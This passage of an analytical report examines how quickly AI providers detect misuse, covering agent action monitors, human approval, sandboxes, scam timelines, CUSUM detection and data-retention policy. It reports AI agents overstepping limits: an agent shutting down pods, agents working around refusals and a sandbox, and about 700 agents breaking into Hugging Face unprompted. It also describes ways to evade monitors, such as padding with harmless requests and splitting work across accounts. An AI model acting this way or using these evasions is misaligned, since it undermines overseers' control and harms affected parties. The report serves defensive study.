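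The exact scores also depend on where the window opens, which is partly a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose the message at which it opens in the decomposition attacks. A second model labelled 40 of the transcripts and chose the same message in 27. If flags up to four messages before the window also count as timely, the best monitor's score rises from 50% to 63%.

Refusals raise a similar problem. When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have started the harm, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense if a monitor is used only to stop actions, but the user had attempted an attack, so a provider might want to watch the account more closely.

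### Reviewing a call before it runs

Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* describes Watcher, a monitor for coding agents that checks an action before it runs if that action alone could cause irreversible harm. A separate review later looks for patterns across many messages and never stops the agent. The most thorough version of this review starts automatically only if a session has been quiet for an hour and an earlier check gave one of the session's actions a high risk score. The session's owner can also request it.

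Like the chat filters, Watcher runs its fast checks first. Fixed rules settle the obvious cases. A quick model then reviews the other actions and can approve them but not reject them. A more careful model scores each remaining action from 1 to 10 and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the developer.

Auto mode in Claude Code also reviews actions before they run. It first applies the user's own rules against particular actions, and then a second model (the classifier) blocks anything Anthropic considers irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, but an alert five minutes later might have come too late to prevent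 the losses.

The classifier still missed 7% of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks after Anthropic improved it, down from 12%. In another test, commissioned by Anthropic from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That test can't show much about the classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without it.

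An agent may also respond to a block by trying a similar action. OpenAI's Codex has a check of this kind, Auto-review, for certain commands that run outside a restricted environment. In a test at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a refusal 5% of the time, while Astra never did. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. After two blocks in a row, Watcher refers to the developer the next action it would have blocked.

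The reviewer can also fail. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict, which matches OpenAI's advice on sensitive security actions. When the part of Watcher on the developer's machine stops responding, Watcher normally waits about ten seconds and then denies the action. If the grading fails, Watcher asks the developer by default, but a company can choose to let such actions through. Letting them through keeps the agent working during an outage, but it also allows anyone who can overload the reviewer to disable it.

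### Asking a person to confirm

OpenAI advises developers to pause an agent before any ambiguous or high-risk change until a person approves it. It also gives its own agents a policy that tells them when to ask, for example before making a purchase. In OpenAI's tests, which used simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. It didn't reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which stayed at a little over 4%, possibly because an agent has no reason to ask about a message if it doesn't realise the message contains confidential data.

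People also stop reading what they approve. Claude Code users accept 97% of requests to run an action. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of the requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen at least 50 requests. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

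The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the code. Even so, the gap is very large. Using the testers alongside the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to only 943.

Human review may work better when people are asked rarely and only about important decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. A company could let the classifier handle routine actions and ask a person only about irreversible ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

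Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't help if the user is the attacker, because they will approve it. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders, but the user can turn auto mode off or run the command by hand. These checks work best against hijacked agents and honest mistakes. For malicious users, the provider needs monitors that the user can't disable.

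### Limits on what an agent can reach

A company can restrict an agent's access so that a missed attack does less damage. For example, it can run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and the networks it can contact. An agent that can't reach the internet can't email a stolen file, even if no monitor notices the attempt. OpenAI advises developers to enforce file and network limits separately from the review of each action, and to keep logs for later investigation.

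Limits on what an agent can do take effect without delay, but they also restrict legitimate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An assistant that books travel needs internet access and a means of payment, so a sandbox that removed the risk would also stop it from booking travel. The company can still reduce the risk, for instance with a spending limit or a list of approved recipients.

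### Watching Astra while it works

OpenAI's monitor for Astra's tool use doesn't delay actions while it checks them. If an agent sends one confidential file and then starts to send a second, the monitor may stop only the second.

The monitor looks for agents that exceed their user's instructions, so it could catch a hijacked agent. But an agent that obeys a malicious user may not look suspicious, because it is following instructions. OpenAI has separate misuse monitors that can block answers about biology and cybersecurity, but someone who directs an agent to cause another kind of harm may face fewer checks.

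The earliest warning can come from Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitor reads along with the actions. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information there, but OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are still recognisable without incriminating reasoning. If the action itself is the first visible evidence, though, a monitor that doesn't block actions has no time to prevent the harm.

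OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own research, in which activation probes check every token and pass concerns on to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, so the whole response could take an hour. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

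Detecting misuse within an hour is far too slow when a single tool call causes the harm, but it may be fast enough when an agent needs many actions to cause it. OpenAI describes an internal case in which an agent took an hour to get around its sandbox's limits. OpenAI argues that checking individual actions is no longer sufficient for agents that run for hours or days, because each action may look acceptable while the whole sequence does not. Such agents need both a check before each irreversible action and a slower monitor that follows the entire job.

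### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and they went beyond the test without anyone asking them to. Although no customer misused the agents, the incident is relevant to how fast misuse must be detected, because a provider has to stop a misused agent in much the same way.

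OpenAI dates one part of the episode to 19 July, when five agents ran commands on its own research computers. In its August announcement, the company didn't say when the break-in began, who first noticed it or when it ended. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Researchers discovered the message board only later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

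According to the announcement, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, so the failure to stop the agents in time delayed the company's work by weeks.

Gaps in monitoring may have contributed to the break-in. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It doesn't say whether it monitored the July test. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

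The number of agents also affects what a fast response has to do. Pausing a single conversation, as OpenAI's monitor can do for a ChatGPT user, would have stopped one agent out of about 700. In its research systems, OpenAI now alerts staff who can stop an entire workload.

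## Scams and the moment the money moves

An agent can leak a file on its own, but most scams succeed only if the victim does something. According to The Star's *Singapore passes bill that lets police control bank accounts* (2025), in 86% of the scams reported in Singapore, victims mostly sent or withdrew the money themselves. Until the victim hands over the money, anyone who convinces them that it's a scam can prevent the loss. After that, somebody has to stop the money before the scammers move it out of reach.

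Scammers first prepare false identities, websites and documents. They then contact possible victims, persuade the ones who respond, and get them to pay. Finally, they launder the money by moving it through other accounts until its origin is hard to trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls contact, persuasion and payment the ping, the zing and the sting.

### From first contact to payment

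Some scammers need only a phone call, while others spend weeks on one victim. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Scam | Time from contact to payment | When a warning still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Call in a cloned voice | Minutes | During the call |
| Fake invoice | Hours to weeks, depending on when the company pays | Before the payment, and for a few days afterwards if the money went by bank transfer |
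| Romance or investment fraud | Days to months, often with several payments | Before each payment |

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes "distress" scams in which the caller uses a cloned voice, an AI imitation of a real person's voice, to sound like a relative in trouble. The FBI doesn't say how long these calls last, but the scam depends on the victim acting before checking the story.

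The FBI classes fake invoices as business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier, lawyer or manager and asks for a payment. Losses in the 24,768 complaints from 2025 totaled about $3.05 billion, an average of roughly $123,000 per complaint. The email may arrive days before the company pays, but nobody there has a reason to check it in that time if it looks genuine.

Investment fraud usually takes much longer. Victims of cryptocurrency investment scams reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025, more than victims of any other kind of fraud. The scammers show victims invented profits on a fake trading platform, encourage larger deposits, and charge "taxes" and fees when victims try to withdraw their money.

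Because the payments tend to grow, a late warning can still save most of the money. Suppose a scam would take $50 from a victim, then $200, then $800, then $3,000. Stopping it after the third payment would prevent about three quarters of the loss.

### What the AI provider sees

The provider can see a scam much better before the victim pays than afterward. OpenAI's February report describes Date Bait, a romance scam against Indonesian men that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent men on to Telegram, a messaging app. There, human staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill" and blocked the victim once he had paid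 it.

| Stage | Examples from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases | What the AI provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Forged passports, fake lawyers' membership cards, code for dating apps | The request and the finished document or code |
| Contact | Advertisements, cold messages, dating profiles | The text, but often not who receives it |
| Persuasion | Romantic messages, promises of guaranteed returns, translated replies | Much of the conversation, if the scammer pastes it in or a model writes it |
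| Payment | Invented fees and fines, requests for a screenshot of the transfer | The demand, and sometimes the proof of payment |
| Laundering | Transfers between accounts | Usually nothing, unless the scammers ask for help with their bookkeeping |

Most messages to victims would look harmless to a monitor that checked them one at a time. People translate love letters and write to customers about late payments every day. A request to tell a client about new bank details could come from an honest bookkeeper or from someone sending a fake invoice.

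The scammers' paperwork was often more revealing. The Date Bait network had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the final payment the scammers hoped to take. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A monitor could recognise a daily report of this kind from a single request, possibly while many of the men listed still had money to lose.

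The fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report left fewer clues of this kind. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps and advertised the people on them as real, but about three quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins they bought in the app.

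The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion or roleplay app, and Anthropic says the deception and the payments were not visible inside any exchange. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps convincing. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness, but stayed in character. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the messages might have flagged those conversations.

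Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or more than 100 a minute. No team of reviewers could read them all, but the volume is a clue when thousands of similar personas share the same instructions. The studio spread its traffic across many throwaway accounts, so finding that pattern requires linking accounts over time.

The companies say little about how long these operations lasted. Anthropic gives the two weeks in April but no date for the bans. OpenAI says Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but not when the scam started or when the company closed the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, dates the company's action against another Cambodian network only to "earlier this year". That network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. OpenAI's *Scam operations*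 (2025) gives a three-month period in which the company disrupted several operations, but not how long the scammers had been active.

### How long the money can still come back

A bank can ask the receiving bank to return a transfer, but this works only while the money is still there. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, says it has the best chance of stopping or recovering a fraudulent wire transfer if law enforcement hears about it within 72 hours.

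The FBI has a team that contacts banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to take $1.16 billion, and helped freeze $679 million, or 58%. For transfers within the United States, the share was 61%, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting the domestic figures from the total gives about 52% for transfers abroad. The FBI calls the 61% a recovery rate, but it is the share of money frozen, and victims may not have received that money back yet.

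These percentages are much better than most victims can expect. The team handled 3,900 incidents in a year when the complaint center received more than a million complaints, and the frozen money equals only about 3% of all reported losses. Many victims report too late or make payments that a bank can't recall. A cryptocurrency payment, for example, has no receiving bank that can send it back.

Some victims are lucky, such as the home buyers who wired more than $449,000 in August 2025 after receiving an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The full amount was still in the account when the FBI's request reached the receiving bank.

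The previous March, a buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI team had the money frozen. The account's owner was the victim of another scam, whose organisers had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. That April, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

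AI providers could help in a similar way. If OpenAI finds an account number in a scammer's payment instructions, it may be too late to help the person who received them, but warning the bank could protect the next target.

Paying can also expose a victim to a second scam. In an operation that OpenAI named False Witness, scammers posed as lawyers who recover stolen money and demanded fees in advance. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. A victim who learns of the first scam too late to get the payment back can still avoid the second.

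### Slowing the payment down

Banks can gain time by holding a payment before it leaves. In Britain they normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, although many transfers arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that reasonably suspects fraud by someone other than the payer can take up to 72 hours longer (Lessar and Baxter, 2024). It must establish its grounds for suspicion by the end of that next business day and can't hold the payment longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

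Those 72 hours are more useful than the 72 hours in FinCEN's advice, because the money hasn't left yet. But the bank has to become suspicious first, and the rule allows a delay but doesn't require one, as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pointed out when it consulted on its guidance.

Singapore went further with a law that took effect on 1 July 2025. If police reasonably believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's accounts and credit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An order lasts 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, or about six months in total. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) describes the orders as a last resort.

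Police have rarely used restriction orders. They had issued 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the ministry's *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The country recorded 26,587 scam cases in the first half of 2024 alone. An order may protect the savings of someone who refuses to believe a warning, but only if police learn about that person before the money is gone.

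### What a day of delay costs

A hypothetical example can test whether batch review is fast enough for a fraud that takes weeks. In this example, a scam draws in 10 people a day who will eventually pay, or about 300 a month. The provider reviews stored traffic at fixed intervals and recognises the scam at the first review. A person then takes one day to confirm the finding and close the accounts. In the worst case, the scam begins just after a review.

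| Time between reviews | Longest time until closure | People drawn in | Already paid, if persuasion takes three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 hours | about 10 | 0 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 20 | 0 |
| 1 week | 8 days | 80 | 0 |
| 30 days | 31 days | 310 | 100 |

If victims pay on the day the scammers contact them, everyone in the third column has already lost money. Weekly review then leaves 60 more victims than daily review. Switching from daily to hourly review protects only about 10 more people, because the human check still takes a day. Automatically pausing the account during that check would protect almost all of the remaining 10, but could interrupt honest users.

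In the slow scam, a weekly review comes two weeks before anyone pays, so the table shows zeros for it. Those zeros are correct only if closing the accounts ends the conversations. In Date Bait, the men were already talking to human staff on Telegram, who could have continued by hand or with another model. The 80 people drawn in by the eighth day are therefore still at risk unless somebody warns them.

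Warnings can work for some victims. In 2025 an FBI program called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. That figure depends on what they would otherwise have lost, so it's less certain than a count of frozen money. Still, agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000.

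The lists of victims in the Date Bait reports could have served the same purpose, if they contained enough detail to find the men. OpenAI's account of the case doesn't mention anyone warning them.

The table also assumes that every review catches the operation. If a weekly review misses it once, closure can take 15 days and the number of people drawn in rises to 150. When an operation is very large, even a short delay exposes many more people. If all 25,000 users of the fake dating apps had joined at a steady rate during the two weeks that Anthropic studied, each day would have added about 1,800 people. Many of them probably paid little or nothing, but the studio could take small payments from the start, so there was no three-week window in which to stop it before any money moved.

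Weekly review is therefore good enough only for frauds that build up slowly, and only if the provider or someone else reaches the victims afterwards. Daily review is considerably better for operations that collect money from the first day.

### Where stopping a scam costs least

An AI provider can stop a large scam with little effort because closing one group of accounts can interrupt thousands of conversations. The provider may not have to recognise the fraud. Anthropic says its general controls against account abuse often shut down accounts like those behind the dating apps, because those accounts come through reseller networks that break its rules. This advantage disappears if the scammers quickly replace the accounts or move to another model.

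Messaging platforms have a different advantage, since they can see when one account contacts many strangers and can collect complaints from those people. A lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate the Cambodian network it described in July. Platforms can also warn users inside the fraudulent conversation and keep protecting them after the scammers switch AI models.

A telephone company normally knows who is calling whom but doesn't listen to the call. It can block a number that is calling thousands of people, or one that falsely appears to belong to a bank, before the phone rings. This blocking costs little per call, but it is much less effective against a single call to one family from an ordinary number.

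Banks see the payment whichever model, app or phone the scammers used, but by then the victim already believes the scam. Banks also have to find the fraudulent transfers among a huge number of legitimate ones, and each mistaken hold can delay someone's rent or house purchase.

For a long scam, early action by the AI provider or the messaging platform is probably cheapest, with the bank as a last defence. Singapore is trying to act at all of these points. Its police have directed Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation, and the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (2026) provides for orders to limit services or disable accounts that enable scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam cases fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. The police credit a combination of measures,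 so we can't tell from the figures which one gives the best value.

### Live voices and faces

Batch review can't protect the victim of a cloned-voice call. Suppose the victim sends money five minutes after the caller asks for it. The hypothetical monitor from the deadline example needed up to 6.5 minutes without human review, so it could be a minute and a half too late, or more than eleven minutes too late with human review.

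A company that provides the voice could instead check each sentence before the caller's phone plays it. Long pauses would ruin legitimate conversations, so the check would have to be very fast, perhaps with a slower one used only when something looks suspicious. A single sentence may not be enough to identify a scam, since an actor might also record a tearful plea for bail money. The company would have a stronger case for stopping the call if someone had uploaded a short recording of a person's voice that morning and was now using the cloned voice to ask for an urgent transfer.

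It could also act earlier by requiring proof that the person whose voice is being copied has consented. This check happens during preparation, when an hour's delay does little harm to an honest customer.

The reported losses from these calls are still fairly small. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025, compared with $632 million to investment scams that they said involved AI. Companies reported losing another $30 million to business email compromise involving AI, which can include cloned voices as well as written messages. The true figures may be higher because many victims never learn that a voice or message came from a machine. Even so, the scams that need the fastest checks do not appear to be the ones that cost victims the most.

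Live impersonation doesn't always have to be detected within seconds. The FBI also describes job applicants who use altered voices or video in online interviews, apparently to get access to company networks. An employer who discovers the deception the next day can still withdraw the offer before the applicant receives a password.

Video may also become a bigger problem in slow scams. The dating app studio needed real people for its video calls because Claude couldn't make the calls. If scammers can automate them convincingly, that removes one of the remaining limits on how many victims they can handle, and cautious victims can no longer rely on seeing a face.

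When scammers run voice software on their own computers, no AI provider can check the call. The bank may then be the only company that can give the victim time to think. If it holds the transfer for even an hour, a parent who has just heard what sounded like their child begging for help can hang up and call the child's usual number.

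## Misuse that shows only across many requests

On the fake dating apps, neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange. A provider can't detect misuse like this at the first request, however much it spends on monitoring, because that request doesn't contain enough evidence. It has to wait for more requests and keep some information about the earlier ones. In 2026 this need led to a public dispute between AI companies and their business customers over who may store conversations.

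### Why one request may not be enough

In August, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters a typical case in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes her as saying that such risks often emerge only over several interactions. Network defenders also routinely ask both questions.

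Suppose that 6 in 10,000 requests from attackers ask what a certain security tool detects, compared with 5 in 10,000 from everyone else. The question is then 1.2 times as common among attackers, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, someone who asks this question still has only about a 1.2 in 10,000 chance of being one. A larger model might estimate the ratio more precisely, but the question would remain weak evidence that the user is an attacker.

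Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of working, 300 of them have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A filter may block almost all of these and still let one through. The blocked near-copies are better evidence of the attack than the successful prompt. If the provider paused the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success would be only 18%.

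Stolen credentials are hard to detect because the thief's requests arrive under an honest customer's name. Sorting a large customer database may be normal work for a bank's analysts but unusual for its lawyers, so a monitor needs a record of how the account is normally used.

Spies can also spread a campaign over so many sessions that each contains only a fragment. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor that read only one of those agents' sessions might find a single technical task and no sign of the other targets.

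### Adding up weak evidence

A standard way to combine such clues is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. For each request, the test adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, measured in nats, to the user's running total. This logarithm is positive if the request is more typical of attackers and negative if it is more typical of ordinary users. If the total would fall below zero, the test resets it to zero.

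*new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio of the new request)*

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, h. Here is an invented example with h set to 2.

| Request | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in a report | −0.4 | 0 (reset) |
| List the software versions on a server | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Summarise a meeting | −0.4 | 0 (reset) |
| Find known flaws in one of those versions | +0.8 | 0.8 |
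| Set up a remote connection | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| Write a thank-you email | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask which security tools record such connections | +1.2 | 2.1 (alarm) |

Without the reset, a long history of honest use would protect whoever stole the account from detection. A thousand ordinary requests at an average of −0.1 would bring the total to −100. A thief whose requests each added 0.1 could then send a thousand before the total returned to zero.

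The threshold determines both how long detection takes and how often the alarm goes off by mistake. Once misuse starts, the total rises by the average evidence per harmful request, so

*average number of requests until detection ≈ h ÷ average evidence per harmful request*

For harmless traffic, each time the total restarts from zero, it has at most a 1 in e^h chance of reaching h before it falls back. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h restarts on average, and the average number of requests between false alarms grows roughly as e^h. With h at 2, there could be a false alarm every seven or eight requests, which is too often to be useful.

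For about one false alarm per million requests, the alarm threshold h must be about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. If each harmful request adds 0.1 nats of evidence on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, detection takes about 138 requests (13.8 ÷ 0.1). At 0.5 nats, a ratio of about 1.65, it takes about 28.

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises h to only 18.4, so detection takes a third longer. Better evidence has a larger effect on detection time, since five times as much evidence per request makes detection five times as fast.

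A better way of adding up the same evidence would not help much. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, if the test's assumptions hold, no other method with the same average run between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. Updating the total takes very little computing, so the provider can do it before delivering each answer. The delay comes from waiting for the user to send more requests.

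How long that takes depends on the user.

| User | Time to send 28 requests | Time to send 138 requests |
|---|---|---|
| A person sending 2 requests a day | 14 days | 69 days |
| A person sending 20 a day | 1.4 days | 7 days |
| An agent sending 6 a minute | under 5 minutes | 23 minutes |

A provider can therefore detect a busy agent within minutes, even when each request reveals little. But the harm also grows with each request. The user in the earlier biological example needed 40 answers. If each request gave 0.5 nats of evidence, the provider would on average detect the misuse after about 28 answers. At 0.1 nats, the user would normally have all 40 long before the alarm.

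### How a patient attacker avoids the alarm

These numbers depend on the provider knowing how common each kind of request is among attackers and among ordinary users. It has to guess these rates for a new kind of attack. If the guess is bad enough, the attacker's requests will lower the total, and the alarm may never go off.

The test also treats each request as independent evidence, although real requests come in related groups. A security tester hired for a week may send hundreds of suspicious requests for the same innocent reason, and the test will add each one to the total as new evidence. Among such users, false alarms would be far more common than one in a million.

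Finally, the test assumes that the attacker's requests stay harmful once the misuse has begun and are all added to the same total. A patient attacker can easily violate both assumptions.

One way to delay the alarm is to mix in harmless requests. Suppose a harmful request adds 0.5 to the total on average and a harmless one subtracts 0.5, with individual scores varying around those averages in a bell curve. With one harmless request for every harmful one, the total no longer tends to rise, and the attacker can send about 100 harmful requests before a chance run of high scores sets off the alarm, compared with 28 without harmless requests. With three harmless requests for each harmful one, the number rises to more than 1,000. The lone hacktivist in the cyber cases didn't need to add harmless requests because the stolen keys' owners were already sending them as part of their normal traffic.

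An attacker can also use several accounts, each with its own total. A job of 200 harmful requests, at 0.5 nats each, would set off the alarm after 28 requests from one account. If the attacker divides the job evenly among 20 accounts, each reaches only about 5 nats, well below the threshold of 13.8. The provider can counter this by linking the accounts, for instance through shared payment details, network addresses or unusual instructions. But if it wrongly links the accounts of 20 strangers, it also adds together all their innocent requests that happen to look suspicious.

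The total doesn't shrink while an account is idle, so slowing down doesn't prevent detection unless the provider stops counting older requests. For example, someone who sends two requests a day sends 60 in 30 days. At 0.1 nats each, a monitor limited to that period would collect about 6 nats, less than half the amount needed for detection.

### What a provider has to remember

CUSUM doesn't strictly require stored conversations. A provider could score each request, update one number per user and delete the text. Anthropic already does something similar by keeping safety classifier results for customers with zero data retention.

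However, a monitor that scores requests one at a time misses evidence that appears only when requests are compared. Suppose that Houze's two questions each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the monitor scores them separately, each pair adds about 0.36 nats, and it would take 38 pairs to reach 13.8. But attackers may be ten times as likely as ordinary users to ask both questions about the same company in the same week. In that case, a monitor that compared the texts could add 2.3 nats per pair and would need only six pairs.

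Stored text also lets a provider search past traffic for a method it has only just discovered, and lets someone check whether an alarm was correct. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, accepts that any system detecting behaviour over time must remember something. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he describes the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic as being about how much original content a monitor needs in addition to the signals it derives from that content.

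### From Anthropic's rule to a compromise

The dispute was about business customers who had negotiated zero data retention, many of them in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Other business customers were not affected. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs of ordinary API traffic for up to 30 days by default.

A new Anthropic rule that took effect on 9 June 2026 required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered Fable 5 or the company's other Mythos-class models. For customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the data stayed with Amazon or Google. By default, no Anthropic employee could read it. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged a conversation, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access.

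Many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private test questions. DeepLearning.AI also notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer than 30 days, up to a maximum of two years.

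In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI, a competitor, previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff never see the text. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with the customer's keys.

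*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective, describes how OpenAI's system works for customers who hold their own data. If a safety classifier refers an exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's cloud storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where these records are. It began introducing the system in phases on 22 September.

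By then Anthropic had changed its policy. In early September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to customers' complaints that they could not use the models with sensitive information. The conversations can now stay in the customer's own cloud storage while automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

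The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. This meant giving up those customers' stored data, at least for a few months, less than three weeks after calling such data essential. Established companies may be unlikely to misuse the models deliberately, but someone who steals their keys could still do so.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Organisations that want zero data retention but have not qualified for the new terms must still accept the June rule to use these models.

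OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after notifying the customer in writing. Under what it calls Private Retention, it then stores encrypted content that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. The advance notice is fair to an honest company with one dishonest employee, but if the company itself is the attacker, the notice gives it time to leave.

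### Who stores the data and who gets the alert

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who runs the detection | Who receives alerts | Who acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their platforms | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity | OpenAI can restrict access; the customer investigates |
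| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | OpenAI's automated systems | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity | OpenAI can restrict access; the customer investigates |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Anthropic's automated systems, or Amazon's or Google's on their platforms | The customer | The customer |

OpenAI can suspend access quickly because it can act on an alert's category and severity rating without waiting for the customer. It can also block individual requests as they arrive. But its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is right. If OpenAI suspends a company's authorised security testers, the company has to decide whether to share the relevant text in an appeal.

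Anthropic's announcement leaves the next step to the customer's own staff. Many of these customers have good reasons to insist on that. Lawyers have to protect privileged documents, and banks and drug companies must follow rules about who may see unpublished financial information or safety reports. Their reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance. Customers also told Anthropic that if one more company held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

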